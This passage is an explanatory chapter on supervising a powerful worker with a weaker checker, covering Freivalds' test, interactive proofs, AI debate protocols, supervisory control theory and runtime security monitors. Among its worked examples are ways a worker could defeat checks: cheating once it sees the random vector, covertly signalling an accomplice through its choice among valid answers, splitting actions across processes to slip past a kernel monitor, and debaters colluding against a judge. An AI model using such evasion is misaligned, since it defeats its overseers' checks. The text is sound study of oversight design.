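Controlling a worker's memory and disk space doesn't show whether the worker's results are right. For many problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, so the supervisor can hold each answer until it passes a check, as it did with messages. The supervisor could also repeat the work, but in the reference pair it would need at least a thousand times as long as the worker took. If that were the only way to check results, it would seem to support step 2 of the argument, since repeating the work step by step is emulation.

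### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The worker computes each entry of the product $AB$ by multiplying a row of $A$ by a column of $B$, number by number, and adding the results. If the matrices have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, each entry takes $n$ multiply-adds, and all $n^2$ entries take $n^3$.

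Suppose the worker returns a table $C$ as the product. The supervisor tosses a coin for each of $n$ places to make a vector $r$, a list of zeros and ones, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Multiplying a table by a vector takes only $n^2$ multiply-adds. The test does this three times, for $Br$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, so it takes $3n^2$ in all.

A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry $d_{ij}$ somewhere, and $C$ can pass only if row $i$ of $D$ gives zero:

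$$d_{i1}r_1 + d_{i2}r_2 + \dots + d_{in}r_n = 0.$$

Suppose the supervisor tosses the coin for $r_j$ last. The sum of the other terms is already fixed, and changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $d_{ij}$, which isn't zero. At most one of the two results can make the total zero, so a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes $k$ rounds with fresh coins is at most $2^{-k}$, which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

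The bound of 1/2 depends on choosing each entry of the vector by a fair coin flip. If $r_j$ is 0 nine times out of ten, the check will miss an error confined to column $j$ at least nine times out of ten, even though *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) claims that the vector need not be uniformly random.

Now let one multiply-add be one step for both machines of the reference pair. The check takes no longer than the multiplication if

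$$\frac{3kn^2}{10^6} \le \frac{n^3}{10^9}, \qquad \text{that is, if } n \ge 3{,}000\,k.$$

For $k = 20$, this means tables with 60,000 rows and columns. The worker needs two and a half days to multiply them, and the supervisor needs the same time to check the result.

At 8 bytes per number, the three tables take up 86 GB, most of the worker's memory. The supervisor reads them one number per step, which is exactly its bandwidth, and doesn't store them. It first computes $Br$, a vector of 60,000 numbers that takes 480 KB. The coin tosses take another 7.5 KB. The supervisor then computes $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ one entry at a time, comparing each pair of entries and then discarding them. In total, it uses less than half of its one megabyte of memory.

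It can do much better by choosing the entries of $r$ from a wider range than 0 and 1. If both machines calculate with remainders after division by a large prime $p$, at most one of the $p$ possible values of $r_j$ lets a wrong $C$ pass, so the error probability is at most $1/p$. *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) uses this version to catch malicious computers that each do part of a multiplication. With a prime near $2^{61}$, one round brings the error probability below one in $10^{18}$. The break-even size falls to 3,000, at which the worker takes 27 seconds to compute the product.

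The supervisor's advantage shrinks if the worker uses a faster multiplication method. According to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016), the fastest method known in 1977, Volker Strassen's, took about $n^{2.81}$ steps, and later methods have lowered the exponent to about 2.37. If the worker used Strassen's method, the break-even size for one round would rise from 3,000 to about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. The supervisor wouldn't need to know which method the worker had used.

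### Why the worker must not see the vector

If the worker has $r$ before it hands over $C$, it can cheat. Suppose $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both 1. The worker adds 5 to the first number in some row of the correct product and subtracts 5 from the second. Multiplying that row by $r$ still gives the same total, so the wrong table always passes. Using 20 vectors would hardly hinder a worker that had them all in advance, because it can adjust 60,000 numbers in each row.

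Engineers who want to catch hardware faults sometimes use fixed sums instead. The Huang-Abraham scheme, for example, checks that the rows and columns of the product add up correctly. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many errors pass this check, even in a two-by-two table. For instance, adding 1 to the top left and bottom right numbers and subtracting 1 from the other two leaves every sum unchanged. A stray particle is unlikely to produce that pattern, but a hostile worker could produce it deliberately.

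The contrary worker can't defeat Freivalds' test by running a copy of the supervisor's program, because the worker has to act first and the copy doesn't contain coin tosses the supervisor hasn't made yet. The supervisor needs a source of randomness that the worker can't reproduce, which rules out the simple recipe for pseudo-random numbers described earlier if the worker has the starting number. The supervisor also has to prevent the worker from changing any of the three tables during or after the check. Hardware that limits which memory a program may write to can do that.

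### Which answers a supervisor can check

*Maverick* (2026), a paper about running large language models on an untrusted computer, notes that checking the product of a table and a single vector with Freivalds' test takes as much work as computing it.

If the same table $A$ is used with many vectors, however, the supervisor can prepare by choosing a secret vector $r$ and computing $r^\top A$, the sum of the rows of $A$ weighted by the entries of $r$. When the worker returns $c$ as the product $Ab$, the supervisor tests whether $(r^\top A)b = r^\top c$, which takes $2n$ multiply-adds. For $n = 10{,}000$, the preparation takes 100 seconds. After that, the worker takes 0.1 seconds to compute each product and the supervisor takes 0.02 seconds to check it.

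A small change to the problem can also invalidate the test. Route-planning programs often combine two tables of travel costs by adding pairs of numbers and keeping the smallest total, which gives the cheapest journey with one change. Freivalds' proof subtracts $C$ from $AB$, but no operation undoes taking a minimum. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* reports that verifying these products seems much harder.

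For other problems, the worker can supply a certificate, some extra information that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose it reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21, and adds that

$$21 = 5 \times 105 - 2 \times 252.$$

The supervisor confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 105 and 252 must also divide the right-hand side, so it can't be greater than 21. The check works equally well for numbers with thousands of digits.

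Both methods require an exact statement of what makes an answer correct, so they don't help the supervisor enforce a rule against misleading messages. A correct answer can also do harm. If someone needs a matrix product to design a weapon, the correct product will pass the test.

The number of correct answers also matters. Two matrices have only one product, so a worker whose answer passes the check almost certainly had no choice about its content. If a school asks for a timetable and 1,024 timetables satisfy its rules, the worker can signal 10 bits to an accomplice by its choice of timetable, and the supervisor would find nothing wrong with it.

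### Checkers built into computers

Freivalds' test works for one kind of calculation, but engineers have also designed checkers that cover every program a processor runs. One example is the watchdog processor, a small coprocessor that monitors a larger system. *Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors*, a 1988 survey by Mahmood and McCluskey, showed that a watchdog can detect many errors by monitoring a program's memory accesses and the order in which it executes instructions, with less hardware than a second copy of the system.

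A designer can check the order by dividing the program into blocks that always run from beginning to end and giving the watchdog a list of which block may follow which. The processor reports each block as it finishes, and the watchdog checks it against the list. This detects a jump to the wrong part of the program, but misses a wrong addition if the processor continues along a permitted path. In the reference pair, the supervisor could handle at most one report per 1,000 worker instructions.

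Austin, in *DIVA* (1999), proposed a checker that also catches wrong additions. A fast processor core predicts which way the program will branch and executes instructions out of order, whenever their inputs are ready. The circuits for this are complicated and hard to get right. Austin's core therefore sends each finished instruction, with its inputs and result, to a much simpler checker. One half of the checker recomputes the result from the inputs, and the other half rereads the registers and memory to confirm the inputs. The result becomes final only if both match the core's values. Otherwise, the checker puts in the correct value and restarts the core.

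The checker can use slower circuits because the core has already computed the intermediate results, which lets the checker test many steps at once. Suppose a program starts with 5 and adds 1 four times. The core can't begin the second addition until it has the result of the first. The checker receives all four equations, $5+1=6$, $6+1=7$, $7+1=8$ and $8+1=9$, and four slow adders can test them at the same time. If the starting 5 and all four equations are correct, the final 9 is correct too.

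Austin tested the design by simulating nine standard programs on a core that could start four instructions per cycle. The checker slowed them by 3 per cent on average and by 14 per cent in the worst case, mainly because it competed with the core for access to memory. Giving the checker its own connection to the memory cache reduced the average slowdown to 0.1 per cent. A checker that took four times as many stages per instruction slowed the programs by less than 1 per cent more. Even with an error every 1,000 cycles, the programs ran only 2.6 per cent slower.

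He had not measured the checker's chip area, since nobody had built the checker. He expected the area to be small because the design leaves out the predictors and schedulers that make a core fast.

The checker is simpler than the core, but it must process just as many instructions per second. Freivalds' test reduces the number of operations, so the reference supervisor could use the test but could not act as a DIVA checker. A large group of slow machines might do part of the checker's job. If checking the arithmetic of one instruction takes 10 steps, 10,000 machines like the supervisor could check all the worker's arithmetic as it ran. Confirming the inputs is harder to divide among machines, because it requires reading memory in program order.

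Some computers use full emulation instead. In lockstep duplication, two identical processors execute the same instructions at the same time, and a comparator stops them if their results differ. IBM's G4 mainframe processor, which Austin discusses, duplicates the whole core this way and lets a result take effect only if both copies produce it. This roughly doubles the hardware, as expected from step 3.

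Comparing a processor with an identical copy can reveal only that one of the two has malfunctioned, so it misses flaws in their shared design. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions, and replacing the faulty chips cost the company an estimated 475 million dollars. Two Pentiums in lockstep would have given the same wrong answers, but a DIVA checker with a simpler dividing circuit could have caught them. Both methods check only whether the processor runs a program correctly, so neither would stop a program that correctly deletes a company's accounts.

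Most large servers also contain a management controller, a small processor with its own memory and often its own network connection. A technician can use it to switch the server off, restart it or replace its basic software from another city, even when the main processors have crashed. The controller is usually much slower than the server, has far less memory and doesn't track what the server is computing. It has resource control over the whole machine because it is wired to the power supply and the reset line. This control depends on the wiring being one-way. In 2019 engineers disclosed a flaw in a widely used family of controllers that let a server's main processor read and rewrite the controller's memory, which meant the server could take over the controller.

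### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a single message from the worker, and many problems have no known short certificate. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied what a weak machine can check if it can also ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier chooses its questions partly at random. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound if no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

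Suppose an engineer wants to know how many of the $2^{33}$ possible settings of 33 switches satisfy a list of rules. One setting that satisfies them proves that the number isn't zero, but nobody knows of a short certificate for the exact number. The sum-check protocol, an interactive method, can confirm that number.

First, the supervisor turns the rules into a polynomial $g(x_1, \dots, x_{33})$ that equals 1 for settings that satisfy every rule and 0 for all others. For example, "not $x$" becomes $1 - x$, and "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$. The worker claims that the values of $g$ over all the settings add up to $H$. Both machines calculate with remainders after division by a prime near $2^{61}$. They then take these steps:

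1. The worker sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$. It is supposed to be the sum of $g$ over all settings of the other 32 switches, with $X$ in place of the first.
2. The supervisor checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = H$.
3. The supervisor picks a random number $r_1$ and asks the worker to prove that, with $x_1$ set to $r_1$, the sum over the other switches is $g_1(r_1)$.

Step 3 leaves a claim of the same kind with one fewer switch. After 33 rounds no switches are left, and the supervisor computes $g(r_1, \dots, r_{33})$ itself.

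If $H$ is false, the worker has to send a false polynomial in place of the true $g_1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the correct number, not $H$. If each switch appears in at most three rules, once in each, the polynomials have degree at most 3, so the false one and the true one agree at no more than three values of $X$. The random $r_1$ is almost certainly not one of those values, so the worker then has to defend another false claim. Over 33 rounds, the worker's chance of escaping detection is at most $99/p$, where $p$ is the prime, or less than one in $10^{16}$.

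If working out $g$ once takes 100 steps, the worker can count the settings in about 14 minutes, and the supervisor would need 10 days. Producing the proof takes about four times as many evaluations as counting, so the worker needs roughly an hour. The supervisor can check the proof in perhaps a few thousand steps, which take a few milliseconds. This doesn't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem, since the supervisor still couldn't find the number by itself in that time.

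*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites the most famous result in this field, Adi Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE. It means that a verifier whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question can check any answer that a machine could find with a polynomial amount of memory, even if finding it takes exponentially long. However, the theorem puts no useful limit on how much work the prover, the machine being checked, must do.

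In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a version in which the prover needs only a realistic amount of time. They describe a computation as a circuit of $S$ gates in $d$ layers, regular enough that a short program can generate it. The prover's work is polynomial in $S$. For an input of $n$ bits, the verifier's work is about $n + d$, multiplied by a power of $\log S$. The verifier starts with a claim about the output layer and uses a sum-check to reduce it to a claim about the layer before. It repeats this until it reaches the input, which it can examine directly.

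The number of layers is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Matrix multiplication has few layers, since a machine with enough processors could compute all the entries at once. A worker that applies a rule to its own last result a trillion times needs at least a trillion layers, so the supervisor saves little or no work. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum extended the approach to such long chains, if the computation uses little memory.

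The term $n$ appears because the verifier has to read the input. If the input is the worker's whole memory, reading it takes the reference supervisor hours, however short the proof is.

Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali began another line of work, which produces very short proofs for any claim that has an ordinary certificate, even if the certificate is huge. The prover first sends a fingerprint of a long proof, which commits the prover to its contents, and the verifier then requests a few parts of the proof. As *How to Avoid Debate* notes, these methods protect only against provers with limited computing power, because a sufficiently powerful one could forge the fingerprint. A supervisor that relies on them therefore has to assume a limit on the worker's capacity.

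### Two workers and a judge

A supervisor can check long chains of steps more easily if it has two workers and at least one is reliable. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum studied such arrangements in work published in 2013. Suppose both workers run the same program for a day, or 86.4 trillion steps, and report different results. The supervisor asks each for a fingerprint of its memory halfway through. If the fingerprints differ, the workers first disagreed in the first half, and otherwise in the second. The supervisor keeps halving the range this way, and after 47 questions it has found the first step where the workers disagree, which it can carry out itself. With a suitable fingerprint, it can confirm the few words of memory involved from about a kilobyte of data per word, without reading the other 100 GB.

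The supervisor needs no more capacity than before, but the method requires a second worker as powerful as the first. The emulation still takes place, but on a machine the supervisor doesn't have to trust. The method won't detect an error if both workers return the same wrong result.

AI debate applies the same idea to questions settled by human judgement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complex for people to check. One AI gives an answer, another argues against it, and a person decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the opponent disputes one call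 to a software library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

The 2018 proposal assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. When their power is limited, the proposal faces a problem that Beth Barnes and colleagues encountered in experiments in 2020 and named the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Her opponent can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the million claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the divisor, and finding the false claim would amount to factoring the number, which no known computer can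 do. If he has to pick a claim to challenge, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They proved that there are protocols in which the debater with the correct answer can win with not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. For a legal contract, a person would be shown the same small number of sentences whatever the contract's length. They also proved a version for judges who answer the same question differently on different occasions, and checked that version's main theorem with the proof-checking program Lean.

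The drawback is that a debater has to write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Its opponent then only has to point out one wrong step. In the programming example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Their 2025 protocol lets debaters go into detail only where they disagree, as in the original proposal, but changes the opponent's job. The prover still divides the problem into smaller claims. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

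For the false prime, the estimator can give each of the million claims a probability of 0.999999, which allows for one false claim without identifying which one. If the prover can't find the divisor either, she can't identify a probability that is significantly wrong, and she loses.

The same tactic defeats some honest provers. Suppose the number is prime and the prover offers the same million claims, all of them true. The estimator can again give each claim a probability of 0.999999, which is almost exactly right but leaves serious doubt about whether all of them are true. The theorem therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly affect the conclusion. For a prime number, the prover could instead use a short primality certificate with a few easily checked steps.

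The protocol applies to yes-or-no questions for which a proof exists whichever answer is correct, and for which a machine that can consult human judgement could check that proof in a given number of steps. It must also be possible to divide the problem repeatedly into smaller ones. Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- **Completeness:** a prover who correctly gives a stable division into solvable problems can always win, whatever the estimator does.
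- **Soundness:** against any dishonest prover, an honest estimator can win on average with comparable computing effort, even if the argument is unstable.

Soundness requires the prover to settle on a strategy first, because the proof constructs the estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against itself. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given that others are). Three co-authors found the mistake and replaced these with the separate probability of each claim.

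The result holds only on average, which limits its use for control. The protocol is meant for training, and it succeeds if the prover learns to answer almost all questions correctly. A prover that gave one harmful answer in a billion would lose very little reward, so a supervisor that must stop every harmful answer needs another safeguard. Both results also take human judgement as the standard of truth. If people would consistently misjudge some small claim, a debate that ends on that claim will reward the wrong side.

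The judge in these protocols can be far weaker than the debaters, but the estimator needs about as much computing power as the prover. *How to Avoid Debate* tries to extend interactive proofs with a single efficient prover to computations that consult human judgement. This would remove the need for the estimator, and with it the risk that two powerful machines cooperate against the judge.

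## Supervisors that forbid actions, from 1987

A supervisor that checks answers needs an exact statement of what makes an answer correct. Many rules for machines are simpler, such as keeping a valve shut while someone is inside the tank. To enforce a rule like this, a supervisor only has to recognise and block the forbidden action. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out which rules a supervisor can enforce by blocking, and how to find the least restrictive supervisor for a given rule. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recounts that their main paper appeared in 1987, in the third journal to consider it. A reviewer for another journal had written that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

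### Events that a supervisor can and cannot block

In their 1989 survey of the theory, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham describe the worker as a generator of events. A generator has a set of states, a starting state, and labelled arrows showing which event leads from one state to another. The basic theory includes only the order of events, not their timing.

One of their examples is a factory machine. Its diagram has three circles, marked "idle", "working" and "down", and four arrows that represent events. "Start" goes from idle to working, "finish" from working to idle, "break down" from working to down, and "repair" from down to idle. The machine's possible behaviour is the set of all event sequences that follow these arrows from idle.

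The supervisor can block some events, called controllable, but not others, such as breakdowns, which are called uncontrollable. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to permit next, and the worker then does any one of the things that remain possible. The supervisor never forces the worker to do anything. Wonham and colleagues explain that it is called a supervisor rather than a controller because engineers usually think of a controller as forcing an action.

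Suppose two of these machines stand in a row, with a slot between them that holds one part. When the first machine finishes, it drops a part into the slot, and when the second starts, it takes the part out. If a machine breaks down, it scraps the part it was working on. The rule is that the first machine must never finish while the slot is full, and the second must never start while the slot is empty. The supervisor can block only the two start events.

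The supervisor can't enforce the first half of the rule directly, because "finish" is uncontrollable. Suppose the first machine starts, finishes and starts again while the second stays idle. This doesn't break the rule yet, but the first machine may now finish again, and the supervisor can't prevent it. The supervisor therefore also has to forbid the first machine's second start.

Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition captures this. Let $L$ be the set of all sequences the worker can produce, $K$ the set that a rule permits, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. Assume that $K$ contains the empty sequence and every beginning of every sequence in it. A supervisor can then hold the worker to exactly $K$, a subset of $L$, if and only if

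$$K\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K.$$

The set $K\Sigma_u$ contains every permitted sequence with one uncontrollable event added. If the worker can produce the longer sequence, the rule must permit it too. The original factory rule fails this condition, but it meets the condition once it also forbids the first machine to start while the slot is full.

### The largest permitted behaviour

A supervisor could satisfy the factory rule by never letting either machine start. To exclude such useless solutions, Ramadge and Wonham look for the largest controllable set of sequences within the rule. There is always exactly one, although it may be empty. The union of two controllable sets is also controllable, because any sequence in the union belongs to one of the two sets and stays in that set when an uncontrollable event extends it. Combining all the controllable sets within the rule therefore gives a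 controllable set that contains every other.

When the numbers of states are finite, a designer can find the largest set by deletion. She first removes every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one. If the worker must always be able to complete its task, she also removes states from which it no longer can. She repeats these steps until no more states need to be removed.

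Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. The cat's one-way doors lead around two loops, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, and from 0 to 3 to 4 and back to 0. The mouse has its own doors, which lead around the same loops in the opposite direction. The cat also has a two-way door between rooms 1 and 3 that nobody can close. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms.

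Of the 25 combinations of positions, five are ruled out because they put both animals in the same room. Two more, with the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3 or the other way round, are ruled out because the cat can reach the mouse at any time through the door that nobody can close. Others are ruled out because the animals could not get home from them. From the start, the animals can then reach only six combinations. Both may be at home, the cat may be in room 0, 1 or 3 while the mouse stays in room 4, or the mouse may be in room 0 or 3 while the cat stays in room 2.

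### How small the supervisor can be

A supervisor built directly from this result would have six states, one for each remaining combination, but Ramadge and Wonham reduce it to two. In the first, both animals are at home and the doors out of both home rooms are open. In the second, one animal is out and both those doors are closed. The supervisor doesn't need to record which animal is out, because closing the door of an empty room makes no difference. It needs only one bit of memory, which doesn't record which room the wandering animal is in.

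This step, called supervisor reduction, merges states whenever the same permissions suit both and later events keep the merged states consistent. In the factory, the two machines and the slot can be in 12 combinations under the largest permitted behaviour. The reduced supervisor again has two states. It permits the first machine to start when the slot is empty and the second to start when the slot is full. If each machine contained a computer with 100 GB of memory but still produced only these events, the supervisor would still need one bit.

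The smallest supervisor can be hard to find. Ramadge and Wonham show that deciding whether a given supervisor has an equivalent with at most $k$ states is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They consider this limitation tolerable because a well-structured supervisor is often more useful than a minimal one.

### The model that the designer needs

The designer of the two-state supervisor for the maze had to work with all 25 combinations of positions. If the model of the worker has $m$ states and the model of the rule has $n$, the deletion method needs at most $mn$ rounds, which is quick if $m$ is small. But $m$ grows exponentially with the number of parts in the worker. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have nearly 10 million states. Nobody could apply the method state by state to the worker in the reference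 pair.

Designers can reduce this work by building a separate supervisor for each rule and running them side by side. However, two supervisors that each work well alone may block the worker when combined. If one rule requires task A before task B and another requires B before A, the worker can complete both tasks under either rule alone but can't start either task under both rules. Wonham and colleagues note that checking for such conflicts can again take exponential effort. Designers can also give a higher-level supervisor a model of only the events that matter to it, as a manager might follow finished orders and ignore individual machines. They can also replace lists of states with compact formulas.

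Some rules are easy to enforce even on large systems. Suppose a worker consists of $p$ independent parts with $n$ states each, and the rule is that at most $k$ parts may use some resource at once. The whole worker has $n^p$ states, but Ramadge and Wonham report a method that examines the parts separately, and so decides whether a suitable supervisor exists, and constructs one if it does, in time polynomial in $n$ and $p$. Even a single event shared by several parts can remove this advantage.

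Poor sensors make the design harder. Suppose a supervisor can lock a valve but can't see whether anyone has opened it, and the pump must never start once the valve is open. The supervisor can keep the valve locked until the pump starts, or leave the valve unlocked and forbid the pump from starting. Each option permits something the other forbids, and permitting everything that either one permits would break the rule, so no single supervisor is best. Wonham and colleagues add that even when a suitable rule exists, no method can construct its supervisor in polynomial time in every case, on the usual assumption that P and NP differ.

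The designer therefore needs a model when designing the supervisor, rather than while it runs. The designer can use a larger computer and spend months on the calculation, whereas an emulator has to keep up with the worker. The model also doesn't have to be exact. If the model includes every sequence the worker can produce, plus some it can't, a supervisor that enforces the rule on the model also enforces it on the worker. But the supervisor may then block more than necessary, and the designer loses the guarantee that the worker can finish its task.

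If the supervisor can block every event, $\Sigma_u$ is empty and every rule of this form meets the controllability condition. The designer can then enforce the rule without a model of the worker, and needs one only to find out what the worker could still accomplish under it.

### Monitors that see only the past

Computer security has many cases of this kind, because an operating system often has to run programs that nobody has analysed. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step a program is about to take and can only allow the step or halt the program. The monitor has no information about the program's later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way.

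Schneider derives three requirements for a rule that a monitor can enforce. The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must judge each run separately. The program might stop at any moment, before later steps could correct a violation, so once the beginning of a run breaks the rule, every continuation must break it too. Finally, the monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every violation must be detectable within a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these requirements is called a safety property, so every rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property.

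A rule against leaking secrets fails the first requirement, because a monitor can't detect a leak from a single run. Suppose a program reads a secret number and then prints a 7. It has leaked something only if a different secret would have made it print a different digit, and the run the monitor observes is the same either way.

A rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the goods fails the third, because the goods may still arrive however long a customer has waited. The monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else between payment and delivery, but the seller can still do nothing and never deliver.

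The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. A rule that no program may wait more than ten seconds for the printer is violated at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the tick of a clock is an uncontrollable event. If the rule instead limited the wait to ten million program steps, the monitor could enforce it by halting the programs before they exceeded the limit.

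### One bit of memory

Although a monitor can't enforce a rule against leaks as such, it can enforce a stricter rule that prevents some of them. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it reads a file. The monitor has two states. It starts in "not read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to "read", where it allows everything except sending.

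Suppose the reference supervisor applies this rule to one secret file on the worker. It stores one bit, and would still store only one if the worker had a million times as much memory. It also doesn't have to see most of the worker's steps. Schneider points out that a monitor can ignore any allowed step that doesn't change the monitor's own state. Until the worker first opens the secret file, the supervisor can therefore ignore messages. Hardware traps can pick out the steps it has to see.

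A worker that reads the file at nine in the morning can't send anything for the rest of the day, including harmless messages such as a lunch order. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces a looser one, and that the strictest rule permits no runs at all.

### Rules that need more memory

A monitor needs a separate state for every past that the rule treats differently, no matter how much memory the worker has. This follows from the earlier state-counting argument.

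To enforce a counting rule, a monitor must distinguish an unlimited number of possible histories. For example, a warehouse program may be forbidden to record more parts leaving than have arrived. The monitor must store the difference, and no fixed number of bits is enough for every possible run. But the number of bits needed grows very slowly. Even if a million parts arrived every second and none left, a 64-bit counter would not overflow for more than 500,000 years.

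A rule that no message may be sent twice needs far more memory, because the supervisor must store every earlier message. The worker in the earlier example sends a hundred messages of 1,000 bytes each second, which would fill the supervisor's megabyte in ten seconds. If the supervisor stored an 8-byte fingerprint of each message instead, the memory would last about 21 minutes, but it might occasionally block a new message whose fingerprint matched an old one. A better rule would require each message to begin with a higher number than the last, so that the supervisor needs to store only the latest number.

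Schneider expected practical rules to need only a modest amount of memory, because the protection systems of the time already used little. In 2004 Philip Fong studied monitors whose memory is restricted to a "shallow history", which records the kinds of event that have occurred, but not their order or how often each occurred. Such a monitor needs one bit for each kind of event. It can enforce the rule about the secret file, and also a rule that a consultant who has opened one bank's files may not open a competitor's.

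A monitor that keeps only a shallow history can't enforce a rule that users may upload files only while logged in. After a user logs in and out, the history shows that both kinds of event have occurred. If she logs in again, the history stays the same, but she may now upload files. A single bit that switches on at each login and off at each logout would solve the problem, so the monitor's limitation is what it stores, not how much. In 2008 Chamseddine Talhi, Nadia Tawbi and Mourad Debbabi classified the rules that a monitor can enforce when it has a fixed amount of space for recording the past.

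### Monitors that delay and insert actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it doesn't have to decide about each step immediately. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. When a program tries to take a customer's payment, for example, the monitor can hold the payment back while the program continues as if it had gone through. If the program then dispatches the goods, the monitor releases both actions together. Otherwise, the payment is never taken. Because only completed transactions take effect outside the program, the monitor enforces the rule "every payment is followed by delivery", even though this isn't a safety property.

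Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, stress that a supervisor can hold back an action while the worker continues only if it can convincingly fake that action. It can't delay an email until it sees how the worker reacts to the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Holding actions back also takes memory, and a supervisor that ran out would have to discard messages or stop the worker.

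Not every monitor can suppress every action. Basin (2012) and colleagues therefore refined Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé divide them further into four kinds:

| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | decrypting a file without having the key |
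| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request |
| Observable | no | no | the passage of time |

An action that the monitor can observe but not block is like an uncontrollable event in the factory. If such an action could turn an acceptable run into a violation, the monitor has to intervene one step earlier. A monitor with no model of the program has to treat every such action as a possible next step, so it may have to forbid much more than a supervisor whose designer knew which actions were possible.

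Verification before the program runs can sometimes cover what a monitor can't. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, suggests splitting a large requirement into parts, enforcing some of them while the program runs and proving the others in advance. In such proofs, the number of states grows exponentially, as it does in supervisor design.

### A monitor inside the Linux kernel

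*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) gives an idea of what this kind of monitoring requires in practice. It presents BPFence, which turns written rules into small monitors inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. One rule targets an intruder who reads a private login key, connects to another computer's remote-login port and then runs a command. Each action is common in legitimate programs. The monitor sets one flag when a process reads a key and a second if the process then connects to a remote-login port. If a process with the second flag tries to run a command, the monitor kills the process before the command starts.

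BPFence also checks whether a rule is enforceable before installing it. Some points in the kernel let a monitor refuse an operation, while others only report it afterwards. BPFence rejects any rule that requires the kernel to block something it can only report. A rule might require a program to close each file within five seconds. BPFence accepts this rule only if the response to a violation is an alert, because the violation is time running out, which the kernel cannot block.

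Galletta measured the overhead on a laptop. Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor, and a monitor with one simple rule added 240, or 18 per cent. With 20 forbidding clauses, the monitor added 295 nanoseconds, so extra clauses made little difference. Each additional flag added about 19 nanoseconds. Most of the basic overhead came from working out the file's full name. The slowdown was smaller for a web server under heavy load, which handled 5.5 per cent fewer requests with two of the rules installed, because it spends much of its time on work that doesn't involve the monitor.

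In seven case studies, BPFence blocked or reported every simulated attack and let the corresponding legitimate program run. These results are limited evidence because each test used only one program that reproduced the attack pattern and one that performed similar but harmless operations, and Galletta's threat model assumes that attackers don't try to evade the rules. An intruder who knew the rules could read the key in one process and make the connection in another. BPFence counters the simplest form of this evasion by passing a process's flags on to the processes it creates, but separately started processes could still cooperate to evade the rules.

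The reference supervisor would have ample memory for rules like these. Storing two flags for each of 10,000 processes would take 20 KB, even at a full byte per flag.

### Forbidding without forecasting

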